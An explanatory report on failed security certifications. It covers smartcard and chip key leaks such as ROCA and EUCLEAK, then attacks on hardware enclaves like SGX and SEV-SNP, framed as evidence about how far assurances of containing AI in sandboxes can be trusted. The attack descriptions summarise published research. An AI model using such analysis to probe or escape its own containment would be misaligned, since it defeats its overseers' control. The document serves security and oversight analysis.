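# Confident Security Assurances That Later Failed, and What They Imply for Containing AI

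## What is a security assurance, and when has it failed?

A security assurance is a public statement that a system has a particular security property, such as that a chip keeps its keys secret or that a program running in an isolated environment cannot affect anything outside it. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that security chips made by Infineon leaked secret keys to an attacker with the right equipment and a few minutes of physical access. The flaw had gone unnoticed for about 14 years, during which the chips and the affected code passed about 80 security evaluations, all at one of the two highest grades for resistance to attack.

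People rely on such statements because they can rarely check for themselves. A government office that buys a firewall cannot take it apart and audit it. Most people who hear that an AI company tested a model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and that it could not get out cannot check that either. Containment, which means keeping an AI model's actions within the systems its operators intended, has a short public record, but chips, voting machines and other older systems have a long one, and in many cases we can compare what someone promised with what happened later.

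### Who gives assurances, and on what evidence

The designer usually makes the first security claim. In a description that Roche quotes, Infineon advertised its SLE 78 chip family as having a self-checking processor, a fully encrypted data path and certification levels "up to Common Criteria EAL6+ (high)". A designer knows the product best but profits from selling it, so many buyers want a second opinion. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to provide one. A national authority, such as the BSI in Germany or ANSSI in France, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

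Companies that build on a certified part repeat its security claim to their own customers. *CHES 2016 tutorial part 1*, notes on a talk by Victor Lomné, then of ANSSI, describes this process for smartcards. A card company buys a security chip, adds an operating system and applies for a certificate for the combination. Its client then writes applications for the card and seeks another certificate for the result. Common Criteria, the international standard for these evaluations, lets the evaluators of an upper layer work from a report on the attacks and tests that other evaluators tried on the layer below. This saves a lot of repeated work, but a false assurance about the chip can spread to everything that depends on it.

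The evidence behind an assurance varies widely in strength. Functional testing checks that the product does what its documentation describes. In a design review, evaluators read the specifications and, in more demanding evaluations, the source code or circuit drawings. They may also attack the product, which is called penetration testing. Lomné's talk describes how laboratories do this with smartcards. They use lasers and electron microscopes, and they often know the secret key in advance so that they can tell whether an attack is working. They go through many sample chips because the attacks tend to destroy them.

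A mathematical proof can in principle do better than any amount of testing because it covers every case in the model of the system, but it covers only the model. According to earlier work cited in *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the highest levels of the Common Criteria require formal verification of a product's specification but not of its implementation.

Evaluators can also examine how a developer works, such as how it controls changes to its code. According to atsec's *reflections on security assurance*, examining a product can give very high confidence in one version but very little information about future releases. Examining the process generally gives less confidence in a particular version but more information about future releases.

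### How a Common Criteria evaluation runs

More than thirty countries recognise Common Criteria certificates, and in many of them, whether government bodies may buy a product depends on its certification. Patel (2026), who evaluated network and server products at an American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, describes the evaluation procedure in *SoK*. The account below follows the 2022 text of the standard. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists the main changes in the newest edition of the standard's first part as corrections and revisions to terminology and the wording of conformance claims.

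The vendor begins by writing a Security Target, which sets out the threats the product is meant to counter, the security functions that counter them, and the vendor's assumptions about where the product will run. In general terms, it defines a threat model (the attackers and abilities a system is meant to withstand) and a scope (the parts, configurations and attackers the assurance covers). Vendors often start from a Protection Profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a type of product such as a smartcard or a firewall.

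The Security Target also defines what the laboratory will examine, which need not be the whole product. Common Criteria's examples include a single cryptographic co-processor on a chip, and a database application without the client software that normally goes with it. Everything else counts as the product's environment, and the laboratory does not test assumptions about the environment. Patel points out that a vendor can declare that a company's user directory will handle authentication, which makes authentication an assumption. Each such exclusion may be reasonable, but enough of them can leave the evaluation testing little of substance.

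Evaluators at the laboratory follow the vendor's instructions to configure the product as the Security Target describes. They run the prescribed tests, search for vulnerabilities and record evidence for every verdict. For example, they send a router deliberately broken digital certificates and watch the network traffic to check whether it rejects them for the right reason. The laboratory reports to the national scheme, whose reviewers decide whether to certify the product. The process takes months or years, and Janovsky and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The Security Target and a certification report become public afterwards, but the laboratory's detailed technical report stays confidential, so outsiders can see that the laboratory looked for vulnerabilities but often cannot tell how thoroughly it looked.

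Common Criteria evaluators check separately whether a product's protections, if they worked as described, would counter the threats listed in its Security Target, and whether the protections do work as described. They can judge the first by analysing the Security Target, but they need the product itself to judge the second. A product can pass both checks and still be a poor choice for a buyer facing attackers that the Security Target doesn't cover.

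Many certificates carry an Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL, from 1 to 7. The EAL grades how thorough the evaluation was, not how secure the product is. Resistance to attack has a separate grade, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5, which is based on "attack potential", the effort an attack takes. Laboratories score an attack on a smartcard by the time, number of experts, number of sample chips and inside documentation it needs, and by the price of the equipment. A higher score means a harder attack. Common Criteria (2022) links the two grades as follows.

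| Level | Official name | Attack-resistance grade | Attacker that the product should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | AVA_VAN.1 | No strength given; evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic |
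| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

The step from EAL6 to EAL7 adds more formal analysis and more complete testing against the same assumed attacker. In practice, EAL7 suits only products with a very narrow job. Common Criteria's official list, *Certified Products* (2026), includes two data diodes at EAL7, which are devices designed to let data through in only one direction.

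A vendor can also add individual requirements to a level, which is then marked with a plus sign. The plus sign doesn't show which requirements were added. On the same list, version 7.0.7 of Fortinet's firewall software FortiOS and a one-way network gateway from the company Waterfall are both rated EAL4+. Waterfall's additions include AVA_VAN.5, so the laboratory assumed an attacker with high attack potential. Fortinet's only addition covers how it handles flaws reported later, so its product remains at AVA_VAN.3, two grades lower.

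Under the international recognition agreement, a certificate at EAL3 or above counts as only EAL2 abroad unless the product conforms to one of the jointly developed Protection Profiles. The American scheme no longer uses the levels and requires an exact match with a Protection Profile.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate from a national scheme means that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, using the standard method, and that the scheme reviewed that work. Patel notes that the product may still contain vulnerabilities, that its most popular features may not have been evaluated if they lay outside the evaluation boundary, and that the certificate provides no assurance for other configurations or the next software release.

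Some of the vulnerabilities may even be known. In Common Criteria, a "residual vulnerability" is a weakness that only an attacker stronger than the expected one could use, and finding one is no reason to fail the product. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators need not test whether attacks beyond the assumed level would work, and the procedure tends to disregard attacks two or more steps above that level, so those may not be recorded. For products that follow a Protection Profile, the assumed attacker is often of basic potential. Patel describes this as someone with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, and observes that products worth certifying attract a different class of attacker.

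A well-known example of a modest threat model is the EAL4 evaluation of a version of Windows, which Shapiro analysed. Janovsky and colleagues recount that the evaluation assumed a well-managed community of users who were not hostile. A break-in by a hostile user would therefore not make the certificate false, but the certificate gives little reason to feel safe about a computer that strangers can reach over the internet.

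The standard itself also omits criteria for the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms, so a scheme that wants a judgement on the mathematics has to arrange one separately. It mostly excludes staff, guards and office procedures, even where security depends on them. Common Criteria warns that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results". It also states that nobody should present the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole product.

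The remaining gap is that software can change faster than its certification. Certificates normally stay on the official list for five years, while vendors may ship patches every few weeks. A certificate can be extended to cover small changes to a product, but Patel finds that this process is slower than the patching. An operator may then have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and an uncertified version that fixes it.

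FIPS 140 is a separate US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and carries out encryption. According to atsec, FIPS 140 testing mainly checks whether a module meets set requirements, whereas a Common Criteria evaluation relies more on an open-ended search for vulnerabilities.

### Breaches and exploited breaches

In this report, a breach is a demonstrated violation of the property that someone claimed, whether the demonstration took place in a university laboratory or in a bank robbery. An exploited breach is one that attackers are known to have used against real victims. Roche's result, a laboratory demonstration on purchased devices, is a breach but not an exploited one.

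A laboratory demonstration of a breach is enough to show that an assurance was false. Only exploited breaches count directly as evidence of how much harm followed, and many serious flaws have no known victims. Some of these flaws may still have been exploited, because an owner has nothing to notice if an attacker copies a key and returns the device. The number of known exploited breaches is therefore best read as a lower bound.

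### Four ways for an assurance to fail

Two breaches can look alike in a headline and have very different implications for the next assurance. Most cases fit one of four descriptions.

An assurance was **false within its scope** if the property failed even though the product was the assessed version in the assessed configuration and the threat model included the attacker. This outcome counts most directly against the assessors.

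Some attacks fell **outside the scope** of the assurance because they used a component, configuration or ability that it had excluded. The original statement may still be true as written. Either the threat model was poorly chosen, or buyers mistook a narrow statement for a broad one. More testing within the same scope would not have helped.

An assurance is **overtaken** when it was sound given what was known at the time, but someone later discovers a new kind of attack. This can happen even if the product hasn't changed. Laboratories score attacks partly by the expertise and time they require, and an attack that once took several specialists months of work requires less of both after a researcher publishes the method. The assumed attacker may then be able to exploit a weakness that they previously could not.

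The assessment was right about the system in the laboratory, but the system in use was **deployed differently**. Patel describes several ordinary ways this happens. An administrator turns on an old encryption setting for one outdated client, or a security setting disappears at the first reboot. Often the instructions for the certified configuration are in a supplement that administrators do not know exists.

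It is hardest to distinguish a claim that was false from one that was overtaken by a new kind of attack. A useful test is whether specialists already knew of that kind of attack when the evaluators signed off. If they did, the evaluators missed something they were supposed to check. Testing whether the flaw already existed is less useful, because a leak in a chip is physically present on the day of certification, so in a sense the claim was always false, whatever anyone knew. Judged by what specialists knew, the Infineon claim looks false within its scope, because leaks through electromagnetic radiation were a familiar danger and secure chips are supposed to protect their keys even when an attacker has the chip. People can reasonably disagree about how new an attack must be to count as a new kind.

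"Outside the scope" also needs care because it is the most convenient verdict for a vendor after a breach, and a vendor that can define the scope afterwards can make almost any attack fit it. The scope therefore has to come from documents written before the breach. Where a company gave a broad assurance and published no limits, the fair reading is the broad one. Some cases also belong under two headings, for example when an attack that the threat model excluded works only because an administrator had departed from the certified configuration.

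Comparing cases requires the same facts about each: who claimed what, when, within what scope, on what evidence, what somebody later showed, and how long that took. For certified products, most of this is public. The certificate gives the date and grade, the Security Target gives the scope, and maintenance reports record small changes made since. Usually the evidence is the least public part, because the laboratory's technical report is confidential. A designer's own claims may appear only on a web page or in a press release, and then their exact wording is the only guide to their scope.

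Latency, the delay before a flaw is discovered, can be counted from the flaw's introduction or from the last certification. In the Infineon case, it is about 14 years from the flaw's introduction but about six from 2018, when the chip version inside the YubiKey 5, the login key on which Roche demonstrated the attack, was last certified.

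## What happened to certified smartcards and security chips?

A security chip's main job is to generate a private key, keep it secret, and use it to sign or decrypt for its owner. Anyone may have the matching public key, but a stranger who works out the private key can impersonate the owner. In each of the six cases below, a certified product failed at this job. Chips in Taiwanese and Estonian identity cards generated private keys so easy to guess that an attacker could work them out from the public key alone. In the other four cases, the chips generated sound keys but leaked them during use.

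### Taiwan's citizen cards (2013)

Taiwan's Ministry of the Interior began issuing Citizen Digital Certificate smartcards in 2003. Around 2006 or 2007 it switched to a Chunghwa Telecom card built on a Renesas chip. Bernstein, Chang and colleagues broke some of these cards in 2013, and *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* lists their certifications. The BSI had certified the chip at EAL4+ after tests by the laboratory T-Systems, and the American and Canadian authorities had jointly validated the finished card under FIPS 140-2, at Level 2 of four. In a list of common questions, the ministry's certificate authority told the public that someone who picked up a lost card could not steal the information on it, because the private key stays inside "without leakage".

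Bernstein and colleagues recovered at least 184 private keys using only public keys. The cards used RSA, in which the private key consists of two large prime numbers and the public key contains their product. Finding the primes from the product is infeasible if the chip picked them at random from an enormous range. Some of the Taiwanese cards did not pick them this way, and separate cards even generated the same prime. CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), a web page from a cryptography research centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, attributes this to a manufacturing defect in some of the cards.

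*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reports that the researchers' database held 3.2 million keys, so fewer than one in ten thousand are known to be bad. A laboratory that examined a few dozen sample cards would probably have seen nothing wrong, which is a good reason to make every card test its own random numbers during use.

The certificates apparently did require such tests, and this became the certifiers' defence, though it was made on a public mailing list, not in an official statement. Dillinger (2013), in *Broken RNG renders gov't-issued smartcards easily hackable*, complained that the standards required steps nobody had carried out. Wouter Slegers replied that the certificates were conditional on the software built on top running the mandated random-number tests. Because it did not run them, he argued, the certification results no longer applied.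 Dillinger accepted that this moved some blame away from the certifying agencies but thought it changed little else, because selling cards under those certificates amounted to telling people that the tests were there.

If Slegers was right, the chip's certificate belongs under "deployed differently", because the evaluators approved the chip for use with certain checks and the card maker left them out. That defence is weaker for the card's own FIPS validation, which covered the finished card and should have caught a missing test in its software. Unless the ministry's cards ran different software from the validated version, this assurance looks false within its scope. The latency was six or seven years from the card's introduction. By then the ministry had moved to a newer version with longer keys.

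### ROCA (2017)

Nemec and colleagues found a much more widespread case of bad key generation in chips from Infineon, known as ROCA after the title of their paper. Finding large primes is slow on a smartcard, so Infineon's software library used a shortcut called "Fast Prime". Every prime it produced had a particular structure, which left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. For the shortest keys they studied, each prime came from a pool of about 2⁹⁹ numbers instead of about 2²⁵⁶. The problem affected all chips that generated RSA keys with the library, not just defective ones.

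The researchers had no access to the library's code. They worked out the structure from odd statistics they noticed in a large collection of keys that the cards had generated.

Infineon's library was in products with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates. One was the M7892 B11 controller, which the BSI certified based on tests by TÜV Informationstechnik. When the news broke, Infineon said that the BSI had certified Fast Prime and that the process had revealed no mathematical weakness (quoted in Bernstein and Lange, 2017, *Reconstructing ROCA*).

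Nemec and colleagues dated the library code to 2012 at the latest, which gives a latency of about five years. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported that other researchers had found the weakness in cards issued from 2008 onwards, which would make the latency about nine years.

An attacker could use rented computers to compute a private key from a vulnerable public key. This cost at most $76 for a 1024-bit key and about $40,000 for the more common 2048-bit key, and the average cost was half that. Someone who owned enough hardware and broke many keys would pay mainly for electricity, which the researchers estimated at $944 per 2048-bit key. The structure also made vulnerable keys recognisable within microseconds, which helped owners check their keys but would also have helped attackers choose targets.

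Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. Of the 41 laptops they sampled, 10 had the flaw in their Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that guards the start-up process and disk-encryption keys. They found it in none of 13 bank cards. The largest group of confirmed vulnerable keys came from Estonia, where a public directory let the researchers draw a random sample of 130,152 citizens. About 55% of them had vulnerable keys, as did all 4,414 sampled e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity.

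### How Estonia found out

Estonia had issued cards with the flawed chip since October 2014. People used their cards to log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services, to sign documents and to vote online. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) learned of it from the researchers only on 30 August. RIA had expected to hear of such problems from vendors or through international notification systems, but both failed, according to its review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). The review suggests that the notification systems were better suited to incidents with demonstrated damage than to flaws that nobody was known to have exploited.

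The Estonian government disclosed the possible vulnerability on 5 September. In RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), the authority's head, Taimar Peterkop, called the risk "theoretical" based on the data available at the time and reported no evidence of misuse. Almost 750,000 cards were at risk. RIA restricted access to the database of public keys, and the National Electoral Committee decided the next day to go ahead with online voting in October's local elections, as ERR News' *Survey* reported.

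### The price of an election

Officials defended that decision partly by citing the cost of an attack. Ars Technica quotes them as saying that "large-scale vote fraud is not conceivable" because of the money and computing power it would take. *Criminals could have theoretically made digital clones*, a Postimees article from that week, gives the figures behind this claim as €80,000 to break one card and therefore €60 billion to break all 750,000. A technology adviser at RIA asked who would spend a million euros to get into a pensioner's bank account.

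The price per card was plausible. A forger needed two keys, one to log in and one to sign. At the researchers' worst-case price, the pair would cost about $80,000, which may be where the figure came from. The total was much less useful, because a forger can change an election result without forging every vote in the country. Bernstein and Lange estimated that the real cost was thousands of times lower.

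anarc.at's *ROCA* works through an example. In the 2015 parliamentary election about 600,000 people voted, and the winning party led by 5%, or some 30,000 votes. Using Bernstein and Lange's figures for faster software and dedicated hardware, the article brings the price of a vote down to between €1,000 and €2,000. Closing the gap would then have cost €30 million to €60 million, which a hostile state could afford.

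Counting 30,000 cards instead of 750,000 lowers the €60 billion estimate by a factor of 25. That correction has nothing to do with cryptography, and officials could have made it in September. Cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of 40 to 80.

Estonia started issuing the vulnerable cards only in October 2014, so relatively few voters can have had one in the 2015 election, and the calculation fits an election in 2017 much better. It also includes only the cost of obtaining the keys. An attacker would still have had to cast thousands of false votes without anyone noticing.

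### What the state did

Two months after Estonia called the risk theoretical, its prime minister, Jüri Ratas, announced that the state would suspend the certificates of affected cards until their owners installed an update. Ratas said there was still no known case of identity theft, but that the threat "has become real", according to *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards* (2017). The suspension began on 3 November.

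The cards had not changed since September, but far more people now knew how to attack them. The researchers had announced the flaw on 16 October and withheld the details to give people time to change keys. Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas from the announcement within a day, and within a week, working part-time, they had an attack faster than the original. An estimate of attack cost that is reasonable while a method is secret can therefore go out of date within days of a partial disclosure.

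Estonia could repair its cards without replacing them because each card contained more than one cryptographic library, and an update could bypass the flawed one. Owners could install the update from a home computer with a card reader. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reported that about 330,000 cards were updated in the month after the state suspended 760,000 certificates. In a later review, RIA noted that other countries revoked their certificates, whereas Estonia could suspend them and restore service after the update. RIA also acknowledged that the damage would have been much worse with only one library on the card.

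Infineon rewrote the function and submitted it for a new certification. Busvine (2017) reported in *Infineon says has fixed encryption flaw found by researchers* that the company knew of no successful exploitation of ROCA. Bernstein and Lange's "best guess" was that serious attackers had found the weakness years earlier and used it quietly. They had no direct evidence, but a paper of August 2016 had shown that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random, so the clue was public for more than a year.

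ROCA is better described as an assurance that was false within its scope than as a failure outside it, though this depends on what the certificate covered. Infineon told the public that the BSI had certified the function at fault, Fast Prime, and a buyer would naturally have understood the certificate that way. A chip also fails at the most basic property it offers if anyone can compute its private keys from the public ones. RSA's *ROCA* (2017), a commentary from a security company, argues that certification concerns whether a product implements a function securely, not whether the function itself is secure. On that reading, nobody ever evaluated Fast Prime and the failure lies outside the scope. Common Criteria's lack of criteria for the quality of algorithms gives this some support. The assurance was not overtaken by a new kind of attack, because the mathematics behind ROCA dates from 1996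 and had already been used against the Taiwanese cards.

### Leaks during use: Minerva, TPM-Fail and Titan (2019–2021)

The next three cases concern elliptic-curve signatures, a widely used alternative to RSA. A chip makes one by calculating with its private key and a fresh secret number. If the calculation's duration or the chip's radiation depends on those secrets, an observer may be able to reconstruct the key. Specialists had known about these leaks, called side channels, since the 1990s.

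In October 2019, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University published Minerva, a group of timing leaks in several software libraries and in a smartcard chip from Atmel's AT90SC family. An attacker could recover the chip's key from the timing of about 2,100 signatures. The chip had a FIPS 140-2 certificate, but that standard had no testable requirements for timing attacks and explicitly excluded them. The certificate was therefore accurate, but a buyer would have been wrong to read it as assurance that the chip would keep its key secret.

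A month later, Moghimi, Sunar, Eisenbarth and Heninger published TPM-Fail, which reported timing leaks in two kinds of TPM, Intel's firmware version and a separate STMicroelectronics chip with a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. The failed assumption was that signing takes the same time whatever the secret is. In one demonstration, the researchers recovered a server's key over a network, without access to the machine. Both companies issued corrected firmware. This failure is harder to excuse because a TPM is meant to keep keys from the rest of the computer, and timing was a well-known danger. The assurance for the STMicroelectronics chip was therefore false within its scope.

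Google's Titan Security Key, a device for logging in to online accounts, contained a chip from NXP's P5x family. In 2021 the French security company NinjaLab reported that the chip leaked its elliptic-curve keys through a side channel. Roche, who worked on both this attack and the later one on Infineon, writes that the attack took about ten hours with the device and six more hours of computation, which an attacker could do after returning the device. NXP was gradually replacing the old P5x family. Roche contrasts it with newer Infineon chips that still had active certificates at the top attack-resistance grade, which implies that the P5x certificates had lapsed.

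The certificate had lapsed and did not cover attackers in 2021, so NXP could fairly argue that newer methods had overtaken its chip. But people were still buying the Titan key for its security, and leaks of this general kind were already known when evaluators examined the chip. The Titan assurance was probably also false within its scope, though this is less certain than for TPM-Fail.

### EUCLEAK (2024)

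Exploiting EUCLEAK, the Infineon leak described earlier, took a few minutes with the device, compared with ten hours for the Titan attack. The certificates were also current. The evaluations that missed the leak ran from 2010 to 2024, at attack-resistance grade 4 for TPMs and grade 5 for the other chips. Roche also counts a little under 30 smaller certificate updates.

The measuring equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche used a better oscilloscope for the YubiKey itself, which added about €30,000, but was confident the cheaper one would have worked. The computation afterwards took about 24 hours, and Roche expected more engineering to bring it under one hour.

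The need for physical access is still a serious obstacle. The attacker has to take the device without the owner noticing, open its plastic case, reseal it convincingly, and return it. Roche opened two new YubiKeys, one in a few minutes and the other in a few seconds, but did not study how to repackage them. Each online account has its own key, so an attacker must take new measurements for every account. If the device serves as a second factor, the attacker also needs the owner's password. NinjaLab therefore advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because they protect against phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords), which is far more common than this kind of theft.

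The affected companies gave different assessments:

- Yubico acknowledged within a week that every YubiKey 5 was affected. It was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version on 6 May 2024. Owners cannot update the firmware of a YubiKey, so keys sold before then remain vulnerable.
- Feitian, whose smartcard Roche had used to develop the attack, replied that it had updated that product years before and that its current products used its own library.
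- Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its security chips were affected, but by late July it had a working patch. It offered Roche a patched TPM to examine. Roche declined, because without the source code it would have been hard to verify the change, and left that to the evaluation laboratories.

The patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when Roche published in September. Later that month the BSI declared the German identity card not vulnerable. Roche then asked, through the news site heise online, whether the BSI had certified other products with the flaw. The BSI replied that it had issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software and was still analyzing other products. The new certificates do not help chips already in use that nobody can update.

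The strongest argument for calling EUCLEAK "overtaken" is that Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this algorithm, which a 2020 research paper had described as considered safe for lack of contrary evidence. The attack also took two years of on-and-off work, and Roche gave up on it for a while in 2023.

But much of that effort went into reconstructing code that evaluation laboratories are allowed to read. The first warning sign, a sensitive calculation whose duration varied, was visible in the early measurements. Infineon had also anticipated the danger, because its library disguised the secret number with a random mask. The assumption that this mask was large enough failed, and Infineon fixed the flaw by enlarging it. Evaluators at the highest grade should have checked whether the mask was large enough, so "false within its scope" still fits best.

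The BSI's 2015 certificate for the M7892 B11 controller covered both the RSA library with the ROCA flaw and version 1.02.013 of Infineon's elliptic-curve library, the version in the Feitian card on which Roche first demonstrated EUCLEAK. After ROCA, CRoCS suggested switching affected devices to elliptic-curve keys. This was sound advice, because it replaced a flaw that anyone could exploit remotely with one that required physical access to the device, though nobody knew about the second flaw at the time. The BSI certified the controller with the same elliptic-curve library again in 2020, at EAL6+, which reflects badly on the recertification because ROCA had given everyone a reason to look harder three years earlier.

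### The cases compared

| Case | Claim | Breach | Latency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's citizen cards | Private key stays in the card; chip EAL4+, card FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | 2013: researchers recovered at least 184 keys from public data | 6–7 years from the card's introduction | Chip: deployed differently. Card: probably false within scope |
| ROCA | Infineon chips generate secure RSA keys; EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 | 2017: private keys computable from public keys | At least 5 years from the flaw's introduction, perhaps 9 | False within scope, though some argue outside it |
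| Minerva | Atmel chip protects its keys; FIPS 140-2 | 2019: key leaked through timing | Unclear | Outside the scope of the FIPS certificate |
| TPM-Fail | STMicroelectronics TPM protects its keys; EAL4+ | 2019: key leaked through timing | Unclear | False within scope |
| Titan | NXP chip keeps keys from someone holding the device; certificates apparently lapsed | 2021: key leaked through a side channel in about 10 hours | Unclear | Probably false within scope, arguably overtaken |
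| EUCLEAK | Infineon chips keep keys from someone holding the device; up to EAL6+ | 2024: key leaked through radiation in a few minutes | About 14 years from the flaw's introduction | False within scope, arguably overtaken |

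## What happened to hardware enclaves?

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected area of an ordinary processor, meant to keep a program and its data safe on a computer that somebody else owns and runs. This is harder than guarding a few keys inside a device that its owner usually carries, as a security chip does. A hospital could use an enclave to analyse patient records on a rented cloud server without letting the cloud company read them.

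### What an enclave promises

The basic promise of a hardware enclave is that nobody outside it can read its data (secrecy) or change its data or program (integrity). Both protections should hold even if an attacker controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that runs the server's virtual machines. On an ordinary computer, the operating system and hypervisor can read and change everything.

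A remote user cannot inspect the machine, so the processor also provides attestation, a signed report of which software started in the enclave. The manufacturer vouches for the signing key, and the user checks the signature before sending any secrets. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that this lets one company run the chip, another secure it, and the customer control the data.

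Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015 to let developers keep selected code and data from being read or altered, even by the operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine. AMD presented it in a 2020 paper, "Strengthening VM isolation with integrity protection and more". Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), followed in 2023. Cloud companies sell these technologies as "confidential computing".

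In documents published from 2020 to 2022, Intel and AMD said that enclaves do not fully protect against someone with physical access (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*). Security reviews often leave out some side channels as well. For instance, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) did not cover attacks that reveal which parts of memory a protected machine is using.

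SGX's guarantees also narrowed in 2021, when Intel moved it from PCs to mainstream servers. The PC version could encrypt at most 512 megabytes of memory. It mixed a changing value into the encryption, so the same data looked different each time the processor wrote it. Servers needed up to a terabyte, and Intel switched to a scheme in which the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. According to Chuang and colleagues, the change removed integrity guarantees and protection against replay, in which an attacker puts old data back in place of new. Intel kept the name SGX, so a buyer who remembered the original could easily have missed the difference.

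### Attacks by software alone

Foreshadow, published in August 2018, revealed a serious failure of SGX against the kind of attacker it was designed to stop. Processors save time by working ahead on instructions they may later discard. Intel had assumed that this would not expose enclave data, but researchers showed that it did and extracted a machine's attestation key without physical access to it. Intel fixed the flaw with new microcode (the updatable code inside a processor) and renewed the attestation keys.

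Foreshadow came three years after SGX launched in 2015. Nobody had publicly described this kind of attack at launch, so the original assurance was overtaken by a new kind of attack. That excuse weakened with each later leak. In 2020 the SGAxe attack recovered SGX attestation keys again. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk adds the 2023 Downfall attack, which affected some chips that Intel had released after Foreshadow. For those chips, "false within scope" describes the assurance better. Intel had warned developers that SGX did not stop every side channel, but it treated these leaks as its own flaws and patched them.

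AMD's record is similar. The same timeline describes CacheWarp, also from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of SEV-SNP. A protected virtual machine was supposed to read back the last value it had written, but the attack let a hostile hypervisor make it read an older one. AMD had published its paper with "integrity" in the title almost four years earlier. It patched the processors that offered SEV-SNP but not two older generations, because it had never promised integrity for those.

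In February 2025 Google found that AMD processors used an insecure method to check microcode signatures. The assumption that only AMD could write microcode for its chips was therefore false, and someone who controlled a server could load their own under SEV-SNP.

Researchers found more flaws in 2026. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described a software-only method for extracting the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's "Milan" server chips. Proof that a chip's firmware was up to date was therefore not enough to show that the chip could be trusted.

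Two further attacks on SEV-SNP became public in November. One of them, Mior, from researchers at ETH Zurich, undermined the assumption that AMD's security co-processor correctly sets up a table recording who owns each page of memory. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. In the laboratory, the researchers read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious machine's attestation report describe a harmless one. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that AMD "explicitly distrusts" the start-up firmware. The attack therefore falls within AMD's own threat model, which means the assurance was false within its scope.

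Some of the same researchers had corrupted that table at start-up in two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked. AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior, because Mior relied on a separate flaw. The researchers' own summary, XCA's *Mior* (2026), says they corrupted the chip's internal routing "yet again". A patch in this area should therefore give buyers only limited reassurance until AMD changes the start-up process more fundamentally.

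The other November attack, Skyfall, came from ETH Zurich and Google. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack used gaps in AMD's earlier fixes for a group of timing leaks disclosed in July 2025. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD's fixes for Mior and Skyfall are dated 12 August, but customers have to get updates through their server maker. AMD planned to send server makers the firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so Mior became public before many customers could have protected themselves.

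That same week, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. They were among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed together, some still without a fix.

### Tampering with voltage and memory modules

Some attacks make the hardware malfunction instead of exploiting a mistake in its logic. Plundervolt, published in December 2019, did this by changing the processor's voltage. Intel let the operating system adjust the voltage and assumed that enclaves would still calculate correctly. Researchers used this control to cause errors inside SGX enclaves and recover keys. The attack required control of the operating system, which SGX was supposed to withstand, but no physical access. Intel's update let owners lock the voltage controls, and attestation could then show whether they were locked.

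BadRAM, a 2024 paper, described an attack on SEV-SNP using memory modules, the removable boards that hold a server's main memory. SEV-SNP relied on each module to report its size correctly. A module altered to report a false size could make two addresses lead to the same place in memory, a problem called aliasing, which let an attacker get around AMD's access controls. BadRAM put the cost of the equipment at about $10.

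Intel engineers had already named aliasing as the largest remaining concern when they discussed the new memory encryption for servers in *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), a paper that Chuang and colleagues date to 2021. AMD responded to BadRAM with a start-up check for aliases, which Intel's server chips also perform.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A check at start-up helps only if the memory keeps behaving the same way afterwards. In the autumn of 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham demonstrated Battering RAM, an attack that defeats such a check using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. According to the researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the interposer began by "behaving transparently during startup and passing all trust checks". It created aliases only later, when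 there were no further checks for them.

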